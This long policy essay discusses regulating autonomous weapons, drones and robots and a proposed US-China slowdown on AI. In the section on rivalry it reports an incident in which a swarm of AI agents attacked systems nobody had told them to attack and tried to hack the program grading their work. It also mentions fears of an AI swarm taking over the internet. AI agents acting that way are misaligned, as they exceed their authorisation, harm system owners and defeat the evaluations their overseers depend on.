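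Opponents answer that legal duties fall on states and people, not machines, so someone is always responsible. The ICRC agrees that commanders remain accountable. The gap therefore lies more in proving fault than in identifying who is responsible. Fixed limits on targets, area and time would help, because it is much easier for a court to establish that a commander left a weapon running for six hours under a one-hour limit than to reconstruct what he should have foreseen.

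Both arguments apply to a single death. They would justify a treaty even if autonomous weapons could never kill more people than rifles do, so they don't show that these weapons threaten a civilisation.

### Russell's argument about cheap drones

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a small terrorist group can fly only a few remotely piloted drones at once because they need pilots. If the drones find their own targets, the group can launch as many as it can obtain.

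Russell doesn't think small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would change much. Deaths in a single atrocity might rise from tens to hundreds, and assassination would become easier because there would be no radio link to jam or trace. He worries more about swarms that could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. When he wrote, a quadcopter had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the computer and battery. He expected low-power chips with the AI built in to reduce this to a few centimetres, at which point a million weapons would fit in a standard shipping container.

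A million devices could fit in a 20-foot container, which holds about 33 cubic metres, if each took up no more than 33 cubic centimetres, a cube just over 3 centimetres wide. It is more doubtful whether something that small could carry a battery, sensors and a lethal charge far enough to reach its victim, and defenders would shoot down or net some of the devices.

If one device in ten killed somebody, a container of a million devices would kill 100,000 people, comparable to a nuclear bomb on a city. But killing a tenth of humanity would take about 8,000 containers, or 8 billion devices, which is 500 times the number of drones the world made in 2025. No terrorist group and few states could do that. Judged by deaths alone, Russell's swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but they would fall well short of causing civilisational harm unless their use set off a larger war.

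Concentration of power seems a more likely route to civilisational harm, since a government with enough autonomous weapons would not need its soldiers' consent. Russell mentions that such weapons could hunt individuals by their face or the way they walk, so a regime could kill the few thousand people most likely to organise against it and leave everyone else alone. This would take far fewer drones than a massacre.

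A treaty would not bind a terrorist group, and Russell sees no practical way to stop the software from spreading, so he would restrict the hardware, partly through rules for makers of civilian drones. But he points out that those rules are useless if arms companies sell autonomous weapons to the same groups, which is why he wants governments to ban the development, manufacture and use of these weapons. He also wants remotely piloted weapons built with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that nobody can make them autonomous with a software update.

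### What autonomous weapons do in current wars

News reports often treat remote piloting, AI-assisted targeting and full autonomy as one thing. The evidence for each is very different.

Remotely piloted drones are widespread, including among non-state groups. Russell cites an attack by 13 drones on Russian bases in Syria and an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister as examples of what such groups can do with home-made drones. Some of these drones fly themselves to a chosen place, as a cruise missile does, but a person still picks the target, so they are not autonomous weapons.

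AI-assisted targeting is also well established. Armies have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, and Iran and the Gulf. With lock-on, a common form, a pilot chooses a vehicle and the drone steers itself into it, even if jamming cuts the link. Software can also suggest targets to an officer, who approves or rejects them. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists such decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, and the treaty plans do not cover them. This may be the largest gap in those plans, because an officer who approves a hundred suggestions an hour still makes the final decision but has little time to consider each one.

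Fully autonomous weapons are in service too, mostly for defence. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where no civilians are present, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Landmines are the main exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and they killed so many civilians that most countries banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC now sees a trend towards offensive weapons, swarms and a wider range of targets.

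There is much less evidence of autonomous attacks on people. The usual example is the Kargu, a small Turkish drone whose maker, STM, advertised face recognition and an "autonomous hit" capability. Russell writes that, according to the UN, Kargus were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. This shows that a weapon with an autonomous mode was used in a war, but not that it killed anyone while in that mode. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that the August appeal described the world as "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans, which implies that this had not yet happened.

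Outsiders may be unable to tell when an army switches from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous use of its weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. An army in trouble could change that policy overnight.

### The case against a treaty

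The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. Governments agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and those laws already prohibit using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the law or ban weapons that an army could use lawfully. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which governments can revise as the technology changes. Russia has argued that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests.

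Both sides think the law already forbids weapons nobody can predict, whose use the ICRC compares to blind firing. A treaty would make that explicit for countries that might read the law differently, and developers would know what not to build before they spend money on it. The two sides are furthest apart on the ban on targeting people. The ICRC says that its proposals would go beyond existing law where necessary.

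A second objection is that autonomous weapons may save civilians. Soldiers shoot the wrong people because they are tired, frightened or angry, or because they will die if they wait to be sure. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has clearly identified its target. The United States argued to the expert group in 2018 that automatically identifying and tracking targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

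The ICRC replies that people who promote new weapons often promise greater precision, but today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation. This justifies scepticism but doesn't settle the matter. Most of the weapons in those wars were not autonomous, and greater accuracy does little for civilians if commanders choose to attack more targets. Nobody has published a fair comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers in the same conditions, which would require armies to release data they prefer to keep secret.

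The military argument against a treaty probably influences governments most. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam or trace back to the pilot. An army that faces heavy jamming can lose most of its drones unless they can complete an attack without a pilot. Lock-on solves part of this problem and would remain legal. But it doesn't help if the jamming begins before the pilot has found a target, and one pilot can handle only a few drones. An army short of soldiers might reasonably think that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would stop it from defending its trenches.

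Several European countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat, as ThePrint notes, which suggests that fear can lead governments to abandon even a treaty already in force. They had promised never to use a cheap weapon that kills people indiscriminately, and changed their minds when they thought they might need it. The ICRC would point to blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995, before any army relied on them. But autonomous weapons are much more useful, and governments may already have missed the easiest time to ban them.

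### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States has no law against autonomous weapons. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the March 2026 edition of a Congressional Research Service primer. DoD ManTech explains that the 2023 version requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, adds that the directive sets testing requirements and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The directive does not forbid weapons that target people.

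On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can rely on.

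The episode shows how little protection the directive gives, since a president can have it rewritten in three months without asking Congress. Committees in both houses have approved their own provisions on autonomous weapons, with the Senate's the more detailed, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association) described the provisions' path to final passage as uncertain. Meanwhile the armed forces are reorganising around the technology. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that its planners had received deadlines.

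For a while, a company's terms of sale also acted as a limit. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon, wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March.

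Amodei objected to unreliable weapons, which is closer to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons than to the moral argument against targeting people. In principle, better models would remove his objection. The Pentagon held that elected governments should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Supporters of a treaty could agree and still point out that, without a new treaty or statute, the law leaves the Pentagon a great deal of freedom. Refusals by frontier AI companies would also do little about small armed drones, which can run on much simpler software.

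### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention is a framework with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and supporters of a treaty want a sixth, on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision.

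In 2023 the parties told an expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands chaired the group and wrote a draft, which it revised after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and in September 2026 more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted a report that month, but the United States and Russia had greatly weakened the text.

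The Review Conference, held every five years, was the supporters' best chance to turn this work into treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conference and openly favours a treaty. The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Even so, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish in one year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST reports that the 98 include countries that were merely open to negotiating.

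From then on the text grew weaker with nearly every version.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
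| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. Another sentence now suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which was close to what the United States and Russia had wanted. Nobody seemed sure what Friday's "framework protocol" meant, since the CCW is already a framework.

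The majority made most of its concessions on Friday night. By 2:00 a.m. on Saturday it had given up the commitment to a binding treaty, but the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By 3:30 both terms had been removed, and the conference agreed to the text.

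Løvold attributes the last cuts to Russia. But the United States had also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a ban, according to a Swiss news summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A more flexible Russia might therefore not have been enough.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the agreement a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the agreement empty.

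The Swiss have a point about the wording, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself. If Russia or the United States changed its position, a nearly finished text would be ready. But the group has to agree on that text by consensus, and the parties then have to agree by consensus to make it binding. A government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse at either point as easily as before.

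### Routes outside the CCW

Supporters don't have to wait for the CCW. Human Rights Watch has long noted that a treaty could come from elsewhere if enough governments took the lead. The best precedents are the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, which groups of willing countries negotiated outside the CCW after it had failed to produce a ban. The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote and no country has a veto. It has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, and in 2017 a conference it had convened adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

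Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). The Council can impose binding obligations, but it is not a promising route because the United States and Russia can each veto its resolutions.

A treaty made by willing countries could be much stronger than anything the CCW is likely to produce, since the countries that want to weaken it would not be negotiating it. It could include the ban on targeting people. But those countries would probably not join. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties.

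How much the absence of the great powers matters depends on which argument for a treaty one accepts. If the concern is dignity or the conduct of individual armies, every country that joins is a gain. The landmine treaty also influenced some governments that never signed it, by making mines disreputable. If the fear is a war that machines escalate, or a great power that no longer needs its soldiers' consent, a treaty without the great powers would miss the main danger. Russell's terrorist swarm falls between the two, because the danger depends on who sells the weapons. A treaty could help a good deal there if exporters such as Turkey joined, even without the United States and Russia.

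## The case for regulating uses and products instead of quantities

The proposed treaty would restrict how weapons choose their targets but not how many weapons armies can own. Civilian regulators mostly take the same approach to drones and robots. They set duties for manufacturers and operators, forbid certain uses, and let people buy any number of machines.

The argument for this approach is that harm depends on what a machine does and where. A drone that crashes while spraying a field will probably hurt nobody, but the same drone could kill someone if it fell on a crowd. A cap on the number of drones ignores this difference. It might stop a farmer from buying a drone, but it would not keep permitted drones away from stadiums. Rules on use also avoid a problem with robot permits, because regulators would not have to decide how many robot vacuum cleaners count as one humanoid robot.

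The regulators and companies that take this view are mostly concerned with accidents, crime and public trust, not civilisational harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants "safe, routine, and scalable" drone flights, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, so it is trying to make large fleets easier to run. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, wants lawmakers to ban weapons on general-purpose robots because armed robots threaten public acceptance of the technology. The law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), approves of a state bill for "focusing on specific high-risk uses" and leaving the rest of robotics alone.

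### Civilian drones

In the United States, every drone flown for business needs its own registration number. Hobbyists register once for all their drones, and drones under 250 grams are exempt if flown only for fun. The EU instead registers operators whose drone weighs at least 250 grams, or carries a camera and isn't a toy. European police can therefore trace a drone to its owner, but the register doesn't record how many drones that owner has.

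Remote identification works like a number plate that people nearby can read by radio. The drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and height, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. American regulators have enforced this for most registered drones since March 2024. The EU has required it since January 2024 for many drones sold there and for all flights that need authorisation.

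CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight under Part 107, the American rule for small drones. Without one, the pilot or a chain of observers has to watch the drone for the whole flight, which makes long-distance deliveries and inspections impractical. In the EU, the operator normally assesses the risk to aircraft and to people on the ground, then applies to the national aviation authority for permission. A declaration is enough for a few standard kinds of flight.

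The FAA wants to replace most of the waivers with a general rule, Part 108. It published a draft in August 2025 and had a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 to finish. White House reviewers received the final version in July and still had it on 3 December, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Under the draft's most disputed provision, a pilot whose aircraft doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some areas. The FAA reopened this question for public comment in January, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

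The draft does limit fleet size for several kinds of permit. A delivery company with a permit could operate up to 100 active drones, while the limit for farming, aerial surveying and civic work is 25. A larger fleet would need a certificate, which brings closer supervision, so these limits work like compute thresholds.

These rules help the police find careless pilots. They do much less about someone who builds his own drone, never registers it and leaves out the transmitter. Supporters of the rules can fairly answer that he would ignore a quota too.

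### Weapons on civilian robots

In 2022 six robot makers signed an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. The promise covers only the signatories' own actions, and Mintz notes that other people have since mounted machine guns on robot dogs and sold robots with flamethrowers.

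The makers therefore asked for laws, a campaign that Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) described as part of a public-relations battle against amateurs whose videos of armed robots had drawn millions of views. These companies lose little from a ban on armed robots, which they don't sell, so their support for it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a limit on sales.

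Since 2018, US federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA allows it. Violators can be fined up to $25,000. No equivalent federal law covers ground robots, and several states have tried to fill the gap.

Massachusetts has come closest. Its bill would make it illegal to "manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, or operate" an armed robot or drone (quoted in WBZ NewsRadio, *Boston Dynamics Pushes Lawmakers to Ban Weaponization of Robots*). It would also ban using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain a person, and victims could sue. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, but the Senate had to act before the formal session ended on 31 July 2026, and it probably did not. On 30 November Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote that Americans had no laws protecting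 them from armed police drones and robots (Guariglia 2026, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*). This is slightly overstated, given the federal rule on drones, but he probably would not have written it if Massachusetts had just passed such a law.

California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted police use of robots too much. A New York bill sets penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 but applies to civilians, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In August 2026, San Mateo County in California approved a resolution on commercial humanoids that calls for permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). Unlike Plan A's permits, the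 county's permits don't appear to limit how many humanoids are allowed.

Police and soldiers are the hardest cases for these laws. The Massachusetts bill would exempt federal defence work and the National Guard, and would let the police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving an imminent threat. It would require police to get a warrant where the constitution demands one and to report regularly on how they use robots. Most places require less than this, but a government that wanted to control its population with armed robots could easily write itself a wider exemption.

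### Europe's product law for robots

The European Union has the most detailed civilian law for robots. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines from chainsaws to factory robots and makes the manufacturer responsible for their safety. It leaves out weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, and most household appliances.

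Manufacturers can approve most machines themselves, but those on a short list of riskier products need a check by an outside testing organisation, which the law calls a notified body. The list includes "self-evolving" machine-learning systems that perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near, but it doesn't include humanoids as such.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or might also include neural networks that finished training before sale. Most of the AI now in machines is of the second kind, so the interpretation will determine how many robots an outsider examines.

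In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the AI Act's planned requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* presents the change as removing overlapping rules without making machines less safe.

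The July law also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI meant only for automation, convenience or better performance no longer counts, but according to Parliament's summary, this exemption applies only if a failure would not endanger anyone. The software that moves a humanoid's arms is meant for automation but could injure someone if it failed, so lawyers will probably argue for years about whether software like this is exempt.

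Much of the practical detail comes from technical standards, because a manufacturer who follows an approved standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards for industrial robots generally assume that a robot becomes safe when its power is cut. But a humanoid robot falls over without power and could land on someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

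China is also writing standards for humanoids. Its industry ministry set up a standards committee in 2025 and published a framework in early 2026 that covers areas including components, computing, safety and ethics. Common standards for parts could make humanoids cheaper and faster to produce, so this work may increase their number while making each one safer.

### A humanoid in a European warehouse

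Suppose a company sells a humanoid robot to a warehouse in Rotterdam in March 2027. The robot carries 15-kilogram boxes from shelves to a conveyor, and a neural network analyses its camera footage and slows the robot when a person approaches. The table lists the main checks.

| Subject | What the law requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Assess how the robot could hurt people, including through foreseeable misuse | Manufacturer |
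| Movement | Fence the robot in, fit sensors that detect people, or both | Manufacturer |
| Stopping | Provide stop controls that take priority over the start controls | Manufacturer |
| Tampering | Protect safety software, record changes, and log safety software versions for five years | Manufacturer |
| Supervision | Let a remote supervisor stop the robot, restart it or move it to a safe position | Manufacturer |
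| Person-detecting network | Show that it works safely, if it counts as self-evolving | Notified body |
| Use in the warehouse | Assess the risks to staff and train them | Employer, under workplace safety law |

The Regulation normally requires the motors' power to be off after a stop, but it also permits a monitored stop with the power on. The company could therefore have the robot put down its box and crouch, but it would have to show that this is quick enough to protect a worker standing next to it.

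The notified body would examine only the robot's person-detecting network. If the company persuades the authorities that a network with fixed parameters isn't self-evolving, it may need no outside check. Either way, the company then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and can sell the robot throughout the EU.

If the robot later turns out to be dangerous, national authorities can order the company to fix it or take it off the market, even if it meets every requirement. A government would find it harder to limit sales in advance, because the Regulation forbids member states to obstruct compliant machines for reasons it already covers. For example, a Dutch cap on humanoids justified by workers' safety would probably be illegal.

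Nobody has to ask how many of these robots the company has sold or plans to sell. Nobody asks who could send a command to all of them at once, whether the warehouse could keep its robots running if the manufacturer told them to stop, or how the robots would affect warehouse jobs.

### Judging machines one at a time

Critics object that a fleet can be dangerous even if every robot in it has passed its safety tests. Suppose a company sells 50,000 humanoids, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident each day. There would be an accident about every 20 days. Investigators could study the first few and order a repair before many people were hurt, which is how product law usually works. But if a bad software update made all 50,000 robots dangerous within the same hour, there would be no early accidents to learn from.

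The Machinery Regulation partly covers groups of machines. It treats robots that work together under common control as a single machine, so the manufacturer has to consider how they affect one another. This would cover 20 humanoids sharing a warehouse. It would be hard to apply to 50,000 robots that do unrelated jobs for 2,000 customers, even if they all get their software from the same server.

Updates are another weak point. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that requires new protective measures. A planned update falls outside this definition, so it could reach the whole fleet without triggering a new assessment on that ground.

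Defenders of product law reply that legislators can fix these problems without regulating the number of robots. United Nations rules, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, already require carmakers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity and software updates across the vehicles they sell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends some of these requirements to other connected products, including robots. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they will also have to provide security updates, generally for at least five years.

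The Commission could go further under its existing powers by adding humanoid robots to the list of machines that need an outside check. One criterion for listing is how many people a failure could harm, so the Commission could consider the size of a fleet. New rules could also require companies to test each update on a few robots first and to fit an off switch that no software can override.

This reply works well for hackers and faulty updates, but less well if the danger is the manufacturer or a government that can give the manufacturer orders. The Regulation requires a remotely controlled robot to obey only its "intended control units", which keeps strangers out, but the manufacturer's server may well be one of those units. A law could limit how many robots any one person or company can command, a kind of quota that would still let the total number of robots grow.

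Better product rules would not slow an industrial explosion, because factories could still double their output every year even if every robot were secure, well supervised and harmless to the people around it. Preventing that growth would require a limit on the number of machines, but people who don't expect it to happen have little reason to want more than good product law.

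## The case against restricting hardware

Some opponents think good product law is enough, which makes limits on chips and robots unnecessary. Others accept that the dangers may be real but expect the limits to make things worse. They argue that a country that restrains itself will lose to one that doesn't, that governments will gain powers they shouldn't have, and that the benefits of AI will arrive later.

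### Losing to a rival

Even if the United States and China would both be safer slowing down together, each has a reason to race whatever the other does. An American slowdown hands China the lead if China keeps going, and if China slows down, the United States can still get ahead by carrying on. China faces the same choice. Opponents of limits add that the loser might never recover, because an authoritarian state that built superintelligence first could keep its power over everyone else permanently, which would itself be civilisational harm.

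In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown despite this. The first was Anthropic's chief executive, in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

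Amodei wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he didn't propose that they stop training models. They would need government help to do this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

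President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump accepted guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

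China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Beijing had a specific grievance, because Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) describes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, quotes a University of Hong Kong professor who called the essay an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead".

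Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so he wants America's lead to stay large enough that its companies can slow down without falling behind. But a government that is short of chips because of American export controls has little reason to trust an American proposal for joint restraint. America might still be able to trade the controls away in a deal, though Amodei doesn't propose that.

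The US and Chinese governments did agree on a smaller step at their summit in late September, a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

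### Would China slow down too?

One reply to the rivalry argument is that slowing American companies would also slow the companies that copy them, because there would be fewer advances to copy. A developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, and can learn from published research and products on sale.

Lifland and colleagues' estimates indicate the size of this effect. If China would need a year to close a gap of four to eight months while American companies stood still, it would be advancing at one-third to two-thirds of the present American speed. If American companies slowed to half speed, they would lose about two months of an eight-month lead in the first year at the higher Chinese speed, and none of their lead at the lower one. This calculation is crude, since Chinese companies could get more chips or still find plenty to copy, but it suggests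 that the United States could slow down considerably without soon losing its lead.

How much Chinese companies copy American models is disputed. American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. China's commerce ministry denied this and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Each side's position is awkward for its wider argument. The United States has less to fear from slowing down if Chinese companies depend on copying its models. But if the ministry is right, Chinese companies can keep going by themselves, as American opponents of a slowdown say.

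This reply also doesn't work for robots and drones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, points out that China leads the United States in making humanoid robots, industrial robots and quadcopters, and in generating electricity.

The other reply is to limit both countries at once, as Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement would. Many supporters of a slowdown, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), accept the rivalry argument and favour international action because of it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had said in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. It wanted well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, though whether such checks are possible is a separate problem.

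Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own as a result. The critique of Plan A objects that the plan has no rules for settling a disagreement before it gets that far. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China gives way. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the trigger under Plan A would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for some unrelated purpose.

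One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better mechanism if someone proposed one. He thought that even improvising case by case would be a significant improvement on the present, provided everyone could see the research. That may be true, but two rival governments are unlikely to give each other power over their economies before they know how disputes would be settled.

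The rivalry argument is therefore a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a weak objection to one slowing down moderately. When applied to a joint limit, it mainly shows how hard the negotiations would be. Amodei has accepted much of the argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei now proposes American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and still wants to keep the export controls.

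### Liberty and power

To limit hardware, a government has to know who owns it. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Anyone who wanted to resell chips would need permission. The chips would eventually carry software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt them. Several critics called this Orwellian, and Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, answered them in Astral Codex Ten.

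Alexander compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The American government registers and inspects the factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. As a psychiatrist, he finds the system extremely annoying, with endless forms and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and the rules haven't turned the United States into a police state. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He adds that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including a requirement that chipmakers verify their customers' identities. He saw no protests then from the people who now call Plan A a dystopia.

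He concedes that the restrictions would reduce freedom in three ways. The chip industry, now about as regulated as the average industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of industries. Governments might have to tax consumer electronics for a time. Companies could no longer train new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The comparison with medicines works well for registries and inspections, but less well for what happens inside the data centres. A data centre's records could reveal much more about someone than a pharmacy database showing that they take Xanax. They could include everything that person has asked an AI about their health, business or politics. The critique of Plan A objects that inspectors would have physical access to this traffic in readable form. According to the critique, Plan A would let companies run up to 100,000 H100-equivalents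 worldwide for consumers with a guarantee that they keep no record of the conversations. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If companies used all of this capacity, 99.9% of it would have no guarantee.

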